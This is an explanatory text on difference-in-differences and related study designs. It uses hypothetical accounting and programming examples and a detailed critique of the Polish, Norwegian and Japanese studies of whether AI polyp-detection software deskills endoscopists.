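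Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the software. *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) describes the choice as whether shocks change the outcome by a fixed amount or in proportion to its starting level. If the new test replaced three tumours that everybody used to find with three that nobody can find, both hospitals should lose 3 points. If blurrier images gave radiologists a 15 per cent chance of missing each tumour they would once have found, both should lose 15 per cent of their old score. Renson and Westreich's formula for the proportional case multiplies the adopters' old score by the comparison group's ratio of new score to old, which gives 40 × 17/20 = 34. The adopters found 36, so the estimated effect is +2.

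Statisticians often work with odds, the number of tumours found divided by the number missed. Researchers could also compare the proportional rise in missed tumours, from 60 to 64 among the adopters and from 80 to 83 among the others.

| What would have changed equally at both hospitals | Adopters' predicted score without the software | Actual score | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, in points | 37 | 36 | −1 |
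| Tumours found, in proportion | 34 | 36 | +2 |
| Odds of finding a tumour | 35.3 | 36 | +0.7 |
| Tumours missed, in proportion | 37.8 | 36 | −1.8 |

So even choosing whether to count tumours found or tumours missed can reverse the conclusion. The four methods agree only if the hospitals start from the same score or the comparison hospital's score doesn't change. The accountants' scores nearly meet both conditions. The two offices started at 70 and 64, and the comparison office lost only 1 point, so the proportional method gives −2.9 instead of −3.

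Taking logarithms is one way to rescale an outcome while preserving the order of people's scores. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds under every such rescaling if and only if, without the treatment, the share of people below each possible score would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This is a stronger condition than average scores changing by the same amount.

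In practice this condition holds in only three cases. The first is that adoption was as good as random, so both groups have the same distribution of scores in each period. The second is that neither group's distribution would have changed over time. The third is a mixture of the two. Roth and Sant'Anna illustrate it with a workforce in which half the people are younger workers, whose pay changes over time but has the same distribution in both groups, and half are older workers, whose pay differs between the groups but doesn't change over time. Outside these cases, researchers need a reason to expect parallel trends on the particular scale they use.

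The condition can be checked in part. Suppose 5 per cent of the adopting office scored below 40 before the tool, while the share below 40 in the comparison office fell from 20 to 10 per cent. If both offices would have changed equally without the tool, −5 per cent of the adopters would have scored below 40. That is impossible, so the scale must matter. Roth and Sant'Anna found this problem in American minimum wage data from 2007 to 2015, where the method implied negative numbers of workers earning between about 5 and 7 dollars an hour. When they started from 2010, they found no clear sign of a problem, though passing the check doesn't prove that the choice of scale is harmless.

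### Scale in test scores and detection rates

Test scores are particularly prone to this problem because they have no natural unit. A fall from 90 to 80 and a fall from 50 to 40 are both 10 points, but we can't tell whether they are equal losses of skill. Adding easy questions to the test would change the size of one fall relative to the other. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) makes the related point that, in experiments, whether a treatment helps everyone equally depends on the scale of the test. The problem is worse in a difference-in-differences study, because the scale can change the sign of the average effect.

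Converting scores to grades or to a pass mark does not avoid the choice of scale. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) shows that parallel trends can hold at one cut-off and fail at another. Dang and Nguyen repeated their estimate for every cut-off from 20 to 45 marks. They found clear effects from 23 to 31 marks and none above, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. Each of those estimates needs its own parallel trends assumption. If parallel trends held at every possible cut-off, Roth and Sant'Anna's condition would be met and the scale would not matter. Dang and Nguyen could not test this directly because they had only one earlier year of data.

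A detection rate is an average of yes-or-no results, because a radiologist either finds a tumour or misses it. Roth and Sant'Anna show that recoding these results is harmless. Scoring a find as 10 instead of 1, for example, makes the estimate ten times as large but leaves its sign and meaning unchanged. This does not settle whether the two hospitals' rates would have moved together in percentage points or in odds, as the table shows. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) derives the bias from assuming one when the other is true. That bias is the difference between the two estimates, whichever assumption is wrong.

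Researchers could choose the scale on which the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. This helps, but Roth and Sant'Anna warn that several scales can fit the earlier years and then give different results afterwards. Changing the scale also cannot fix a comparison in which one group started from an unusually good or bad score, as *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) points out. It is safer to pick a comparison group with a similar starting level and to justify the scale before seeing the result. If two defensible scales give opposite signs, as they do for the radiologists, the study has not established whether the tool weakened anyone's skill.

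### The same calculation as a regression

Published studies rarely show the four averages alone. They usually report a regression, which is a formula fitted to the data. For the accountants it is:

Score = 64 + 6 × (adopting office) − 1 × (second test) − 3 × (adopting office and second test)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The comparison office's first score is 64, and the adopting office's second score is 64 + 6 − 1 − 3 = 66. The −3 is the difference-in-differences estimate. Baker and colleagues prove that a regression of this kind always gives the same answer as doing the subtraction by hand.

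When the same people sit both tests, researchers often use a version with "fixed effects" for people and periods:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β × Toolᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is person i's score at time t. The person effect αᵢ is that person's steady level, so if an accountant always scores 10 points higher than her colleagues, that advantage does not affect the estimate. The period effect φₜ is whatever shifts everyone's score at that time, such as a harder test. Toolᵢₜ is 1 for adopters after the tool arrives and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is what remains. The estimate of β is again −3 if everyone sits both tests. If different people sit the test each year, nobody has a second score, so researchers cannot estimate personal levels and have to go back to the version with offices and dates. Dang and Nguyen's students each had a mark for each half of the course, and the estimate was 2.34 with or without person effects.

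The regression makes it easier to calculate margins of error, but it needs the same assumptions as the subtraction. If an accountant was already losing interest in the work when she took up the tool, β includes the resulting decline in her skill. Researchers also still have to choose whether to average over places or over people. When Baker and colleagues ran the regression on the Medicaid expansion and counted every county equally, the expansion appeared to add 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults in its first year. When they weighted counties by population, it appeared to prevent 2.6 deaths per 100,000, though the margin of error was wide. The regression is also no longer equivalent to a simple subtraction when groups adopt at several different dates.

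### Whose effect the estimate leaves out

The −3 is an average over everyone in the adopting office. Every accountant may have lost 3 points, or half may have lost 10 while the other half gained 4. The average also includes accountants who had the tool but never opened it. If only half the office used it, and the rest were unaffected, the users lost 6 points on average. Dang and Nguyen therefore describe their result as the effect of having access to the study materials, since students were free to ignore them.

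The method doesn't identify the effect on people who did not adopt the tool. To learn that effect, the firm would need to know what the comparison office's staff would have scored after a year of using it. Parallel trends concerns only scores without the tool, so it can't be used to infer those scores. Using the tool might have lowered the comparison office's scores by 8 points or raised them by 2, and the four averages would be the same in either case. Applying the −3 to that office requires a separate assumption that the tool affects both offices alike.

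## Before-and-after studies without a comparison group: AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and removes any polyps, which are growths on its lining. The most important polyps are adenomas, because some turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible polyps on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

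### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology), studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The centres had joined ACCEPT, a trial of whether AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer. Its pilot phase began in Poland that December, according to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*. Once the software arrived, the examination date determined whether the endoscopist used it, so the researchers had colonoscopies without AI from both periods, 795 from the three months before and 648 from the three months after.

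The 19 endoscopists were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). If their unassisted performance fell because they had lost skill, that would be deskilling in the strict sense.

Before the AI software was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, though that drop could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after.

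In the notation used for the two accounting offices, this before-and-after estimate is A₂ − A₁, which equals (A₂ − U) + (U − A₁). U is the rate these endoscopists would have reached that winter if the software had never come. The estimate equals the effect of the software only if U = A₁, meaning that detection would have stayed at exactly 28.4 per cent without it. Parallel trends is a weaker assumption, but it needs a comparison group. All four Polish centres adopted the software within about three weeks of one another, so none of them can serve as one.

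The missing comparison group matters because a small background decline in detection would be enough to undo the finding. If detection would have fallen by 1.6 points anyway, or about one patient in every 60, the estimated effect would be −4.4 points, with an interval from −8.9 to 0. A real comparison group would also add its own chance variation. A second group of centres with the same numbers of patients and no change in detection would have left the estimate at −6.0 but widened the interval to about −12.4 to +0.3.

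### What the days without AI can separate

It might seem that switching between days with and without AI solves this problem, since the centres did so by date and not by choice. It answers a different question. Let b be the detection rate before the software, t the change that would have happened anyway, s the change in unassisted performance caused by using the software, and a the help the software gives on the day. If these effects simply add up, the three rates are:

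Before the software: b = 28.4

Afterwards, on days without AI: b + t + s = 22.4

Afterwards, on days with AI: b + t + s + a = 25.3

Subtracting the second rate from the third gives a = 2.9 points. Both t and s drop out because the same endoscopists worked on both kinds of day, in the same months and with the same experience of AI. This is again the loss from removing the tool, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives t + s = −6.0, and the data can't separate the two. The software may have reduced the endoscopists' skill by 6 points in an otherwise stable winter, or it may have had no effect on skill while detection fell by 6 points for other reasons. It could even have improved their skill by 2 points while other factors lowered detection by 8.

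On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. If nothing else changed detection over that time (t = 0), the software's total effect, s + a, was a loss of 3.1 percentage points, although comparing days with and without AI after its introduction shows a gain of 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of detection software may overstate its benefit if doctors in the control group have already lost some skill by using it elsewhere. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7 per cent with the software and 36.7 per cent without it, but notes that assessing this suggestion requires checking whether each trial's control group had used AI.

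Zhou notes that the article does not make clear whether all patients examined without AI in the later period were randomly allocated to that group. If endoscopists sometimes left the software off for other reasons, such as a patient seeming unlikely to have polyps, the 22.4 per cent would partly reflect those choices.

### Other things that changed that winter

The Polish authorities suspended the national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, soon after the centres began using the software. gov.pl's *Opis Programu badań przesiewowych raka jelita grubego* describes a programme for 2019 to 2021, and the Polish Ministry of Health (2022) listed screening as a guaranteed service in a regulation of 24 June 2022. These dates are consistent with a gap that lasted for the rest of the study. People who would have had a screening examination may have asked their doctor for a referral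 instead. Healthy people in their fifties who come for a check are less likely to have an adenoma than older patients under surveillance, so a larger share of them would lower the detection rate even if doctors' skills didn't change. We don't know how many patients came through such referrals.

The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. But 1,382 procedures among 19 endoscopists is fewer than six each per week, which is hardly a full workload. The centres may have given other patients the appointments that used to go to screening. Withdrawal time, the minutes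 an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back, would help settle this because people who are rushing withdraw faster, but Zhou points out that the article does not report it.

Patients in the later period were also younger, which should lower detection, and more often male, which should raise it. The share of women fell from 62 to 55 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.78 times as high in men as in women, and 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The age difference implies detection rates of very roughly 13 per cent in the younger group and 36 per cent in the older one. A drop of seven percentage points in the share of patients aged 60 or over would therefore lower the overall rate by about 1.6 points, enough by itself for the confidence interval to reach zero.

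Budzyń and colleagues found that the decline remained after they adjusted for age and sex, so the differences they measured do not explain it. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma after the software was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), compared with 0.73 before adjustment. But their model appears to have divided patients only at age 60, so it treated a patient of 61 the same as one of 80. Researchers can also reweight the earlier patients to resemble the later ones, but neither method corrects for unrecorded differences, such as whether a patient came because screening had closed.

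The number of adenomas found per patient fits a change in patients slightly better than a loss of vigilance. Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.91 before the software was introduced and 1.92 afterwards, The Hospitalist reports. If endoscopists had become more likely to miss each adenoma, this average should have fallen, because they would also have found fewer in patients who had several. If fewer patients had adenomas, the average could have stayed the same while the detection rate fell. The evidence is weak because it rests on 226 patients before and 145 after, and because endoscopists who find one adenoma may look harder for others.

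Budzyń and Romańczyk told an interviewer they were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. A centre's rate over three months partly reflects luck, so a centre with an unusually lucky autumn will tend to do worse in the winter, with or without AI. But unlucky centres should improve for the same reason, and detection fell in all four. Regression to the mean may therefore help explain why some centres fell further than others, but it does not easily explain the overall decline. The pattern could also arise from an equal proportional decline. If every centre had lost a fifth of its detections, those with higher rates would have lost more percentage points.

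### How the researchers defended the finding

In the same interview, Budzyń and Romańczyk argued that a drop seen in several centres and among most endoscopists points to a real change in behaviour. This consistency is good evidence against a problem at one centre, such as a broken camera, but not against something that affected all of them, such as the national suspension of screening. Results for individual endoscopists add little, because each did only about 42 colonoscopies without AI before the software was introduced and 34 after, so an endoscopist's rate can easily move by 10 points by chance. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who commented on the study for the same article, put the chance variation in his own rate at 8 per cent or more and called the result "certainly a signal".

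Osmani's other objection is that three months is a short time for doctors with nearly three decades of experience to lose a skill. They might instead have changed their habits, as drivers do when they stop checking a mirror because the car has a parking sensor. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was on. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If that habit carries over to days without AI, detection would fall within weeks, and the endoscopists might recover soon after noticing. But the eye-tracking study measured gaze with the software on, so it does not show that the habit carries over.

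Another letter, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It proposes that endoscopists redirect their attention when software reliably does part of the job. They might spend less time looking for faint polyps and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues do not regard this as harmful in itself, provided that hospitals keep up the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend recording detection with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it off.

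Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied to the letters in December 2025. They described their work as designed to generate hypotheses, and called for trials that pay careful attention to control conditions and changes over time. They also wrote that the fall happened once AI "was withdrawn", but the centres were still using it on other days, which matters when comparing the Polish result with later ones.

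### Norway: before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of three phases: before using detection software, while using it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven endoscopists, whom the researchers called inexperienced, had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The other six had done more than 1,000.

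The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's quality register already records this measure, which does not require a laboratory test to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma. The analysis covers 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
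| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had the software, and the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Neither group's rate after it stopped using the software differed clearly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues counted six of the 13 endoscopists as worse afterward, five as better and two as unchanged, and concluded that using the software had neither improved nor eroded unassisted skill.

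Finding no clear change means little unless the study was likely to detect one. The researchers planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, and calculated that this would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. By the usual formula, the chance is 80 per cent with the two groups pooled (1,376 colonoscopies per phase), but only about 50 per cent for one group alone. The inexperienced group did only 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, short of the planned 688. Three of its seven members did 25 or fewer, and one of those did only 14.

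The experienced group is the better match to the Polish endoscopists, and it was larger, with 1,075 colonoscopies before and 1,045 after. If procedures were independent, the trial had about a nine in ten chance of detecting a fall of 6 percentage points in the group's true detection rate, and about a one in three chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. The group's odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but an odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about 4 points, is compatible with the intervals from both countries.

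The experienced Norwegians also may not have relied much on the software, since their detection did not rise while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the software's marks keeps practising the search for polyps, so there is little reason to expect the skill to weaken.

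### What the fixed order still leaves open

The Norwegian study is more informative than a plain before-and-after comparison because it also covers a period after the software was removed. The inexperienced endoscopists' rate rose when the software was introduced and fell part of the way back when it was removed. Steady learning alone would have raised the rate both times, so the pattern suggests that the software helped while it was on.

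Judging the effect on skill means comparing the first phase with the last, but every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, and none spent the same years without AI. The inexperienced group was on average 6.8 months into the study in the first phase and 23.8 months into it in the last. Doctors at that stage normally improve with practice. If practice raised their detection rate by 4 points and the software lowered it by 4 points, the rate would stay the same. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They found that time since an endoscopist's first colonoscopy in the study did not clearly predict detection, but this offers limited reassurance because everyone's time in the study increased from phase to phase.

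The patients changed as well. In the inexperienced group, the median age rose from 56 to 61 between the first and last phases, and the share of patients with symptoms rose from 52 to 63 per cent. The share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found fewer polyps, fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Older patients and fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease should both raise detection, which could hide a loss of skill. The reported odds ratio for this group between the first and last phases is 1.03, almost no change, but it adjusts only for which endoscopist did each procedure, not for differences between patients.

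That ratio is so close to 1, although the group's rate rose by 4.4 points, because the mix of endoscopists changed. The three who did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase had started with the lowest rates, so they counted for much less in the later average. If every endoscopist had kept their earlier rate, the group's rate would still have risen from 31.9 to about 35.8 per cent.

A comparison group would have helped account for the order of phases and the change in patients. If some trainees at the same clinics had worked without the software throughout, their improvement over the same months would have shown how much improvement to expect from the others without it.

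### Japan: rooms with and without AI

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed detection software in half the examination rooms at a single Japanese centre and followed the results from January 2021 to December 2023 (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). The centre divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then paired patients from the two kinds of room who had similar recorded characteristics, giving 2,356 pairs. Endoscopists worked in both kinds of room.

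Okumura and colleagues split the endoscopists at a detection rate of 25 per cent, measured before the software arrived. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when endoscopists do better than a set standard and falls when they do worse. In rooms without AI, the endoscopists with higher initial rates maintained or improved them, while the others showed no clear change. The researchers concluded that unassisted detection had not declined.

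The study covers three years, compared with three months in Poland, so it is more likely to detect a slow loss of skill. But pairing patients addresses differences between the rooms, not changes over the years. The rooms without AI are like the Polish days without AI, because the same endoscopists used the software elsewhere. If the centre's endoscopists would have improved over three years anyway, through practice or better cameras, a steady rate might hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also criticise the study's long period for this reason.

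The pairing also appears to have left differences between the patients. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that endoscopists found more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from serious lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so an endoscopist would be unlikely to miss one with or without AI, and the team thinks unrecorded differences between patients are the likelier explanation. If so, those differences may also have affected the detection rates in the two kinds of room. The team also concedes that it is hard to separate the software's immediate help from skills that endoscopists gained by using it.

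### Comparing the three results

A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes the research on deskilling in colonoscopy as inconsistent. The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 7 less and 6 more experienced | One centre, no novices |
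| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | After AI had gone | In some rooms, while using AI in others |
| Period | About 6 months | About 3½ years, with different start dates | 3 years |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 |
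| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | Did not decline |

The outcome measured in Norway could hide a loss of skill. In a trial that Sánchez describes, much of the extra detection with this kind of software came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors who use it stop looking carefully for small growths, the change would show up in the Polish measure but mostly not in the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that larger polyps matter more to patients. Endoscopists also estimate polyp size by eye, so a change in how generously they estimate would look like a change in detection.

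Pedersen and colleagues give another possible explanation. The Polish endoscopists were using AI on other days of the same week, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If AI makes doctors less watchful for as long as they expect its help, they might do worse on days without it and recover once it is permanently removed. In Norway, the last phase came on average about four months after the middle one for experienced endoscopists, so a dip lasting a few weeks would have affected only part of that phase. But the Japanese endoscopists also moved between work with and without AI, and their unassisted detection did not fall, which counts against this explanation unless something else was raising detection there over the three years.

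None of the studies included endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using the software. On a cautious reading, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists now looks unlikely, at least for larger polyps. A smaller loss, or a temporary drop in attention while the software is in regular use, remains possible.

### A study that could settle the question

Suppose twelve hospitals plan to buy detection software. For the first six months none has it, and researchers record every endoscopist's detection rate. Two hospitals chosen at random then start using it, and another two join every three months. Because the order is random, a hospital's adoption date does not depend on how well its endoscopists are doing.

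After adoption, each hospital leaves the software off on randomly chosen days. Staff find out only that morning, when appointments are already booked, so they can't move a difficult case to a day with AI. The researchers compare the change in unassisted detection at hospitals that have the software with the change over the same months at hospitals still waiting for it. In the earlier notation, the change at the waiting hospitals estimates t, and subtracting it from the change at the other hospitals leaves s. The difference in detection between days with and without AI still gives a, so one study can measure both the software's help and its effect on skill.

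The researchers should record withdrawal time and the number of adenomas found per patient as well as the detection rate, to distinguish rushed examinations from missed polyps. They should exclude endoscopists who work at two hospitals, or count them as users from the day either hospital adopts the software. At the end of the study, a few randomly chosen hospitals could stop using the software entirely for several months, which would show whether any lost skill returns.

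Such a study would have to be large. In the simplest design, where one group adopts AI and another waits, researchers would need about 6,800 colonoscopies without AI for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 28,000, and more if endoscopists respond very differently from one another. ACCEPT shows that research on this scale is possible. According to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, it plans to include about 220,000 people in Europe and Japan and assign them to colonoscopy with or without AI. Comparing those two groups will only measure how much the software helps while it is in use. To measure its effect on skill, the researchers would also need each centre's detection rate from before it joined, and centres still without AI for comparison.

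## When the people being measured change

The twelve-hospital study would follow the same endoscopists throughout. Schools and firms often cannot do this because many of the people they test one year have left by the next. Their averages can then shift because researchers are measuring different people, which is called composition change, rather than because the same people have changed. The mix of patients can also change, as it may have in the Polish colonoscopy study when national screening stopped.

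Suppose an accounting firm tests its new recruits every year without AI. Recruits with an accounting degree always average 80, and recruits without one always average 50. In 2022, 60 per cent have the degree, so the overall average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. By 2025 the firm is growing quickly and only 40 per cent have it, so the average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. The overall average has fallen by 6 points, although neither group's average has changed. If the firm had bought an AI tool in 2023, it might well wrongly attribute the drop to the tool.

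A comparison office would correct this mistake only if its hiring had changed in the same way. If it still recruited 60 per cent graduates, the difference-in-differences estimate would be −6, entirely because of the change in hiring at the first office.

The firm can undo the change by counting each graduate from 2025 one and a half times (60 ÷ 40) and each non-graduate two-thirds of a time (40 ÷ 60). This restores the 2022 mix and brings the average back to 68. The firm could instead reweight the 2022 recruits to the 2025 mix, which makes both averages 62. The choice matters if the tool affects graduates and non-graduates differently. If it lowered non-graduates' scores by 5 points and didn't change graduates' scores, the average loss would be 2 points with the 2022 mix and 3 points with the 2025 mix. The 3-point loss is the effect on the treated, because the 2025 recruits had the tool.

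Reweighting works only for traits that the firm recorded. Suppose that by 2025 the best graduates were going to a rival, so the graduates who joined averaged 76 before they used the tool. The reweighted average would be 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 50 = 65.6, and the firm would still see a loss of 2.4 points that the tool did not cause. The trait must also be one that the tool cannot change. If the firm sorted recruits by university coursework grades, and students had used AI to raise those grades, some recruits who would once have counted as weak would now count as strong.

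### Age, calendar date and date of entry

Comparing entry cohorts directly does not separate the effect of AI tools from the effect of experience. Suppose the programmers at Jonas's firm all take the same fault-finding test in 2026 without AI. Those who joined in 2018 average 76 and those who joined in 2024 average 64, a gap of 2 points for each year of entry. The recent recruits may have learned less because they had a coding assistant, but they also have six years' less experience.

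The firm could instead compare people at the same stage, using the 2018 recruits' scores from 2020 and the 2024 recruits' scores from 2026. But those scores are six years apart, so the test, the programming languages in use and everything else that changed in that time would also differ.

Researchers who study health and social attitudes know this as the age-period-cohort problem. The date of a survey minus a person's age gives the year of birth, and the date of a test minus years of experience gives the year of entry. Once two of the three are fixed, so is the third. This means that quite different accounts can fit the same scores:

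| Change in score for each extra year | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Of experience | +2 | 0 |
| Of joining later | 0 | −2 |
| Of taking the test later | 0 | +2 |

In account A, people gain 2 points for each year on the job, and every entry cohort is equally good. In account B, nobody learns on the job and each yearly cohort is 2 points worse than the last, while something else raises everyone's score by 2 points a year. Under both accounts, a programmer who joined in 2020 and took the test in 2024 scores 8 points above a newcomer who joined and took it in 2018. In account A, the 8 points come from her four years of experience. In account B, she scores 4 points lower for joining two years later and 12 points higher for taking the test six years later. Both accounts predict the same score for every person in every year, so more data would not help to choose between them.

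According to the research project *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, this problem has hindered such work for nearly a century. Researchers have to rule out some accounts by assumption. If they assume only that experience never makes programmers worse, later cohorts can be worse by at most 2 points a year. If they also show that nothing changed scores over calendar time, account A must be right.

The problem affects only steady trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that departures from a straight line can be estimated without such an assumption. If scores were level for everyone who joined up to 2022 and then dropped for those who joined in 2023, no combination of steady trends could produce the drop.

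Even a sudden drop can have a cause other than AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a graduate who joined in the summer of 2023 after a three-year degree had used it for at most a few months of that degree. That graduate had also started university in autumn 2020, when much teaching was online because of the pandemic. Pupils who were 16 when ChatGPT came out had been about 13 when their schools closed. The pandemic therefore disrupted the schooling of the first cohorts to study with AI, and a comparison with older cohorts will attribute the effects of both to AI.

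### Younger and older cohorts in Indonesia

Duflo faced a similar difficulty in her study of Indonesian school building. Younger men had more schooling than older men everywhere, so she compared the age groups in regions that received few new schools and in regions that received many. She also looked at a third group, men who were 18 to 24 in 1974 and who, like those aged 12 to 17, were too old to benefit. The averages below are for men who were earning a wage in 1995.

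| Average years of schooling | Many new schools | Few new schools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 in 1974 | 7.70 | 9.12 | −1.42 |
| Aged 12 to 17 in 1974 | 8.02 | 9.40 | −1.39 |
| Aged 2 to 6 in 1974 | 8.49 | 9.76 | −1.27 |

Regions with many new schools started behind because the government built more schools where fewer children were enrolled. Duflo estimates that the gap in schooling between these regions and those with fewer new schools was 0.12 years smaller among men who were 2 to 6 in 1974 than among men who were 12 to 17.

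The top row is a placebo test, which repeats the calculation where the answer should be zero. Neither of the older groups could have used the new schools, so the gap should not have changed between them. It narrowed by only 0.03 years. This is mildly reassuring, but the margin of error is about 0.19 years in either direction, wide enough to include the main estimate of 0.12.

Duflo also worried that regions with low enrolment might have caught up without the programme. When she allowed regions with different enrolment to follow different trends, the estimated gain from one extra school per 1,000 children rose from 0.12 to 0.15 years of schooling. If catching up explained the result, the estimate should have fallen. She classified men by birthplace rather than by where they went to school, because families might have moved to be near a new school. All the men were born before the programme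 began, so it could not have affected where they were born.

Roodman corrected copying errors in the count of new schools for about 10 per cent of districts. The corrections weakened the main estimates and raised the placebo estimate for schooling. But the share of boys finishing primary school still rose faster in places that received more schools, starting with the first birth cohorts that could have used them. Roodman concludes that the school programme remains the best explanation, though a weaker one than before.

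### Programmers trained before and after a coding assistant

Jonas's firm could use the same design. Suppose some of its offices gave new programmers a coding assistant from 2023 and expected them to use it all day, while other offices used it little. In 2026 all the firm's programmers take the same test without AI. In the heavy-use offices, those who joined in 2016 to 2018 average 76 and those who joined in 2023 to 2025 average 64. In the light-use offices, the averages are 74 and 68. The newer programmers are behind by 12 points in the heavy-use offices and 6 in the light-use offices, so the estimated effect of training with the assistant is −6 points.

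Everybody sits the same test on the same day, so its difficulty cannot explain the result. The older programmers' extra experience cannot explain it either, as long as a year of experience raises scores equally in both kinds of office. The same is true of the pandemic if it disrupted recruits equally in both. The firm could partly check these assumptions by comparing two cohorts that joined before the assistant was introduced. If programmers who joined in 2013 to 2015 average 80 in the heavy-use offices and 78 in the light-use ones, they are 4 points ahead of the 2016 to 2018 cohort in both, and the placebo estimate is zero. But this test only includes people hired before 2019, so it can't show whether online teaching affected later recruits differently in the two kinds of office.

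One feature of the Indonesian study is hard to copy. Men who had left primary school by 1974 could not go back to it, but programmers who joined in 2016 can use a coding assistant now. Suppose that using it every day has cost the older programmers in the heavy-use offices 3 points. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts their loss from the younger programmers' loss:

−6 = effect on the younger programmers − (−3)

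The younger programmers have therefore lost 9 points, and the design understates the harm. The placebo test would not reveal the problem if all the older programmers had lost the same 3 points. The design estimates how much worse it is to learn with the assistant than to take it up later, so it misses any deskilling that both groups share.

Staff in the light-use offices also use the assistant a little, which creates a further problem. Indonesia's comparison regions likewise received new schools, about 1.5 per 1,000 children compared with 2.4 in the other regions. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) points out that schooling rose almost as much in the comparison regions. Estimating how much an extra year of school adds to wages then requires an assumption about whether the gain is the same in both kinds of region. To estimate the effect of an hour of AI use, the firm would similarly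 have to assume that an hour does the same harm in both kinds of office.

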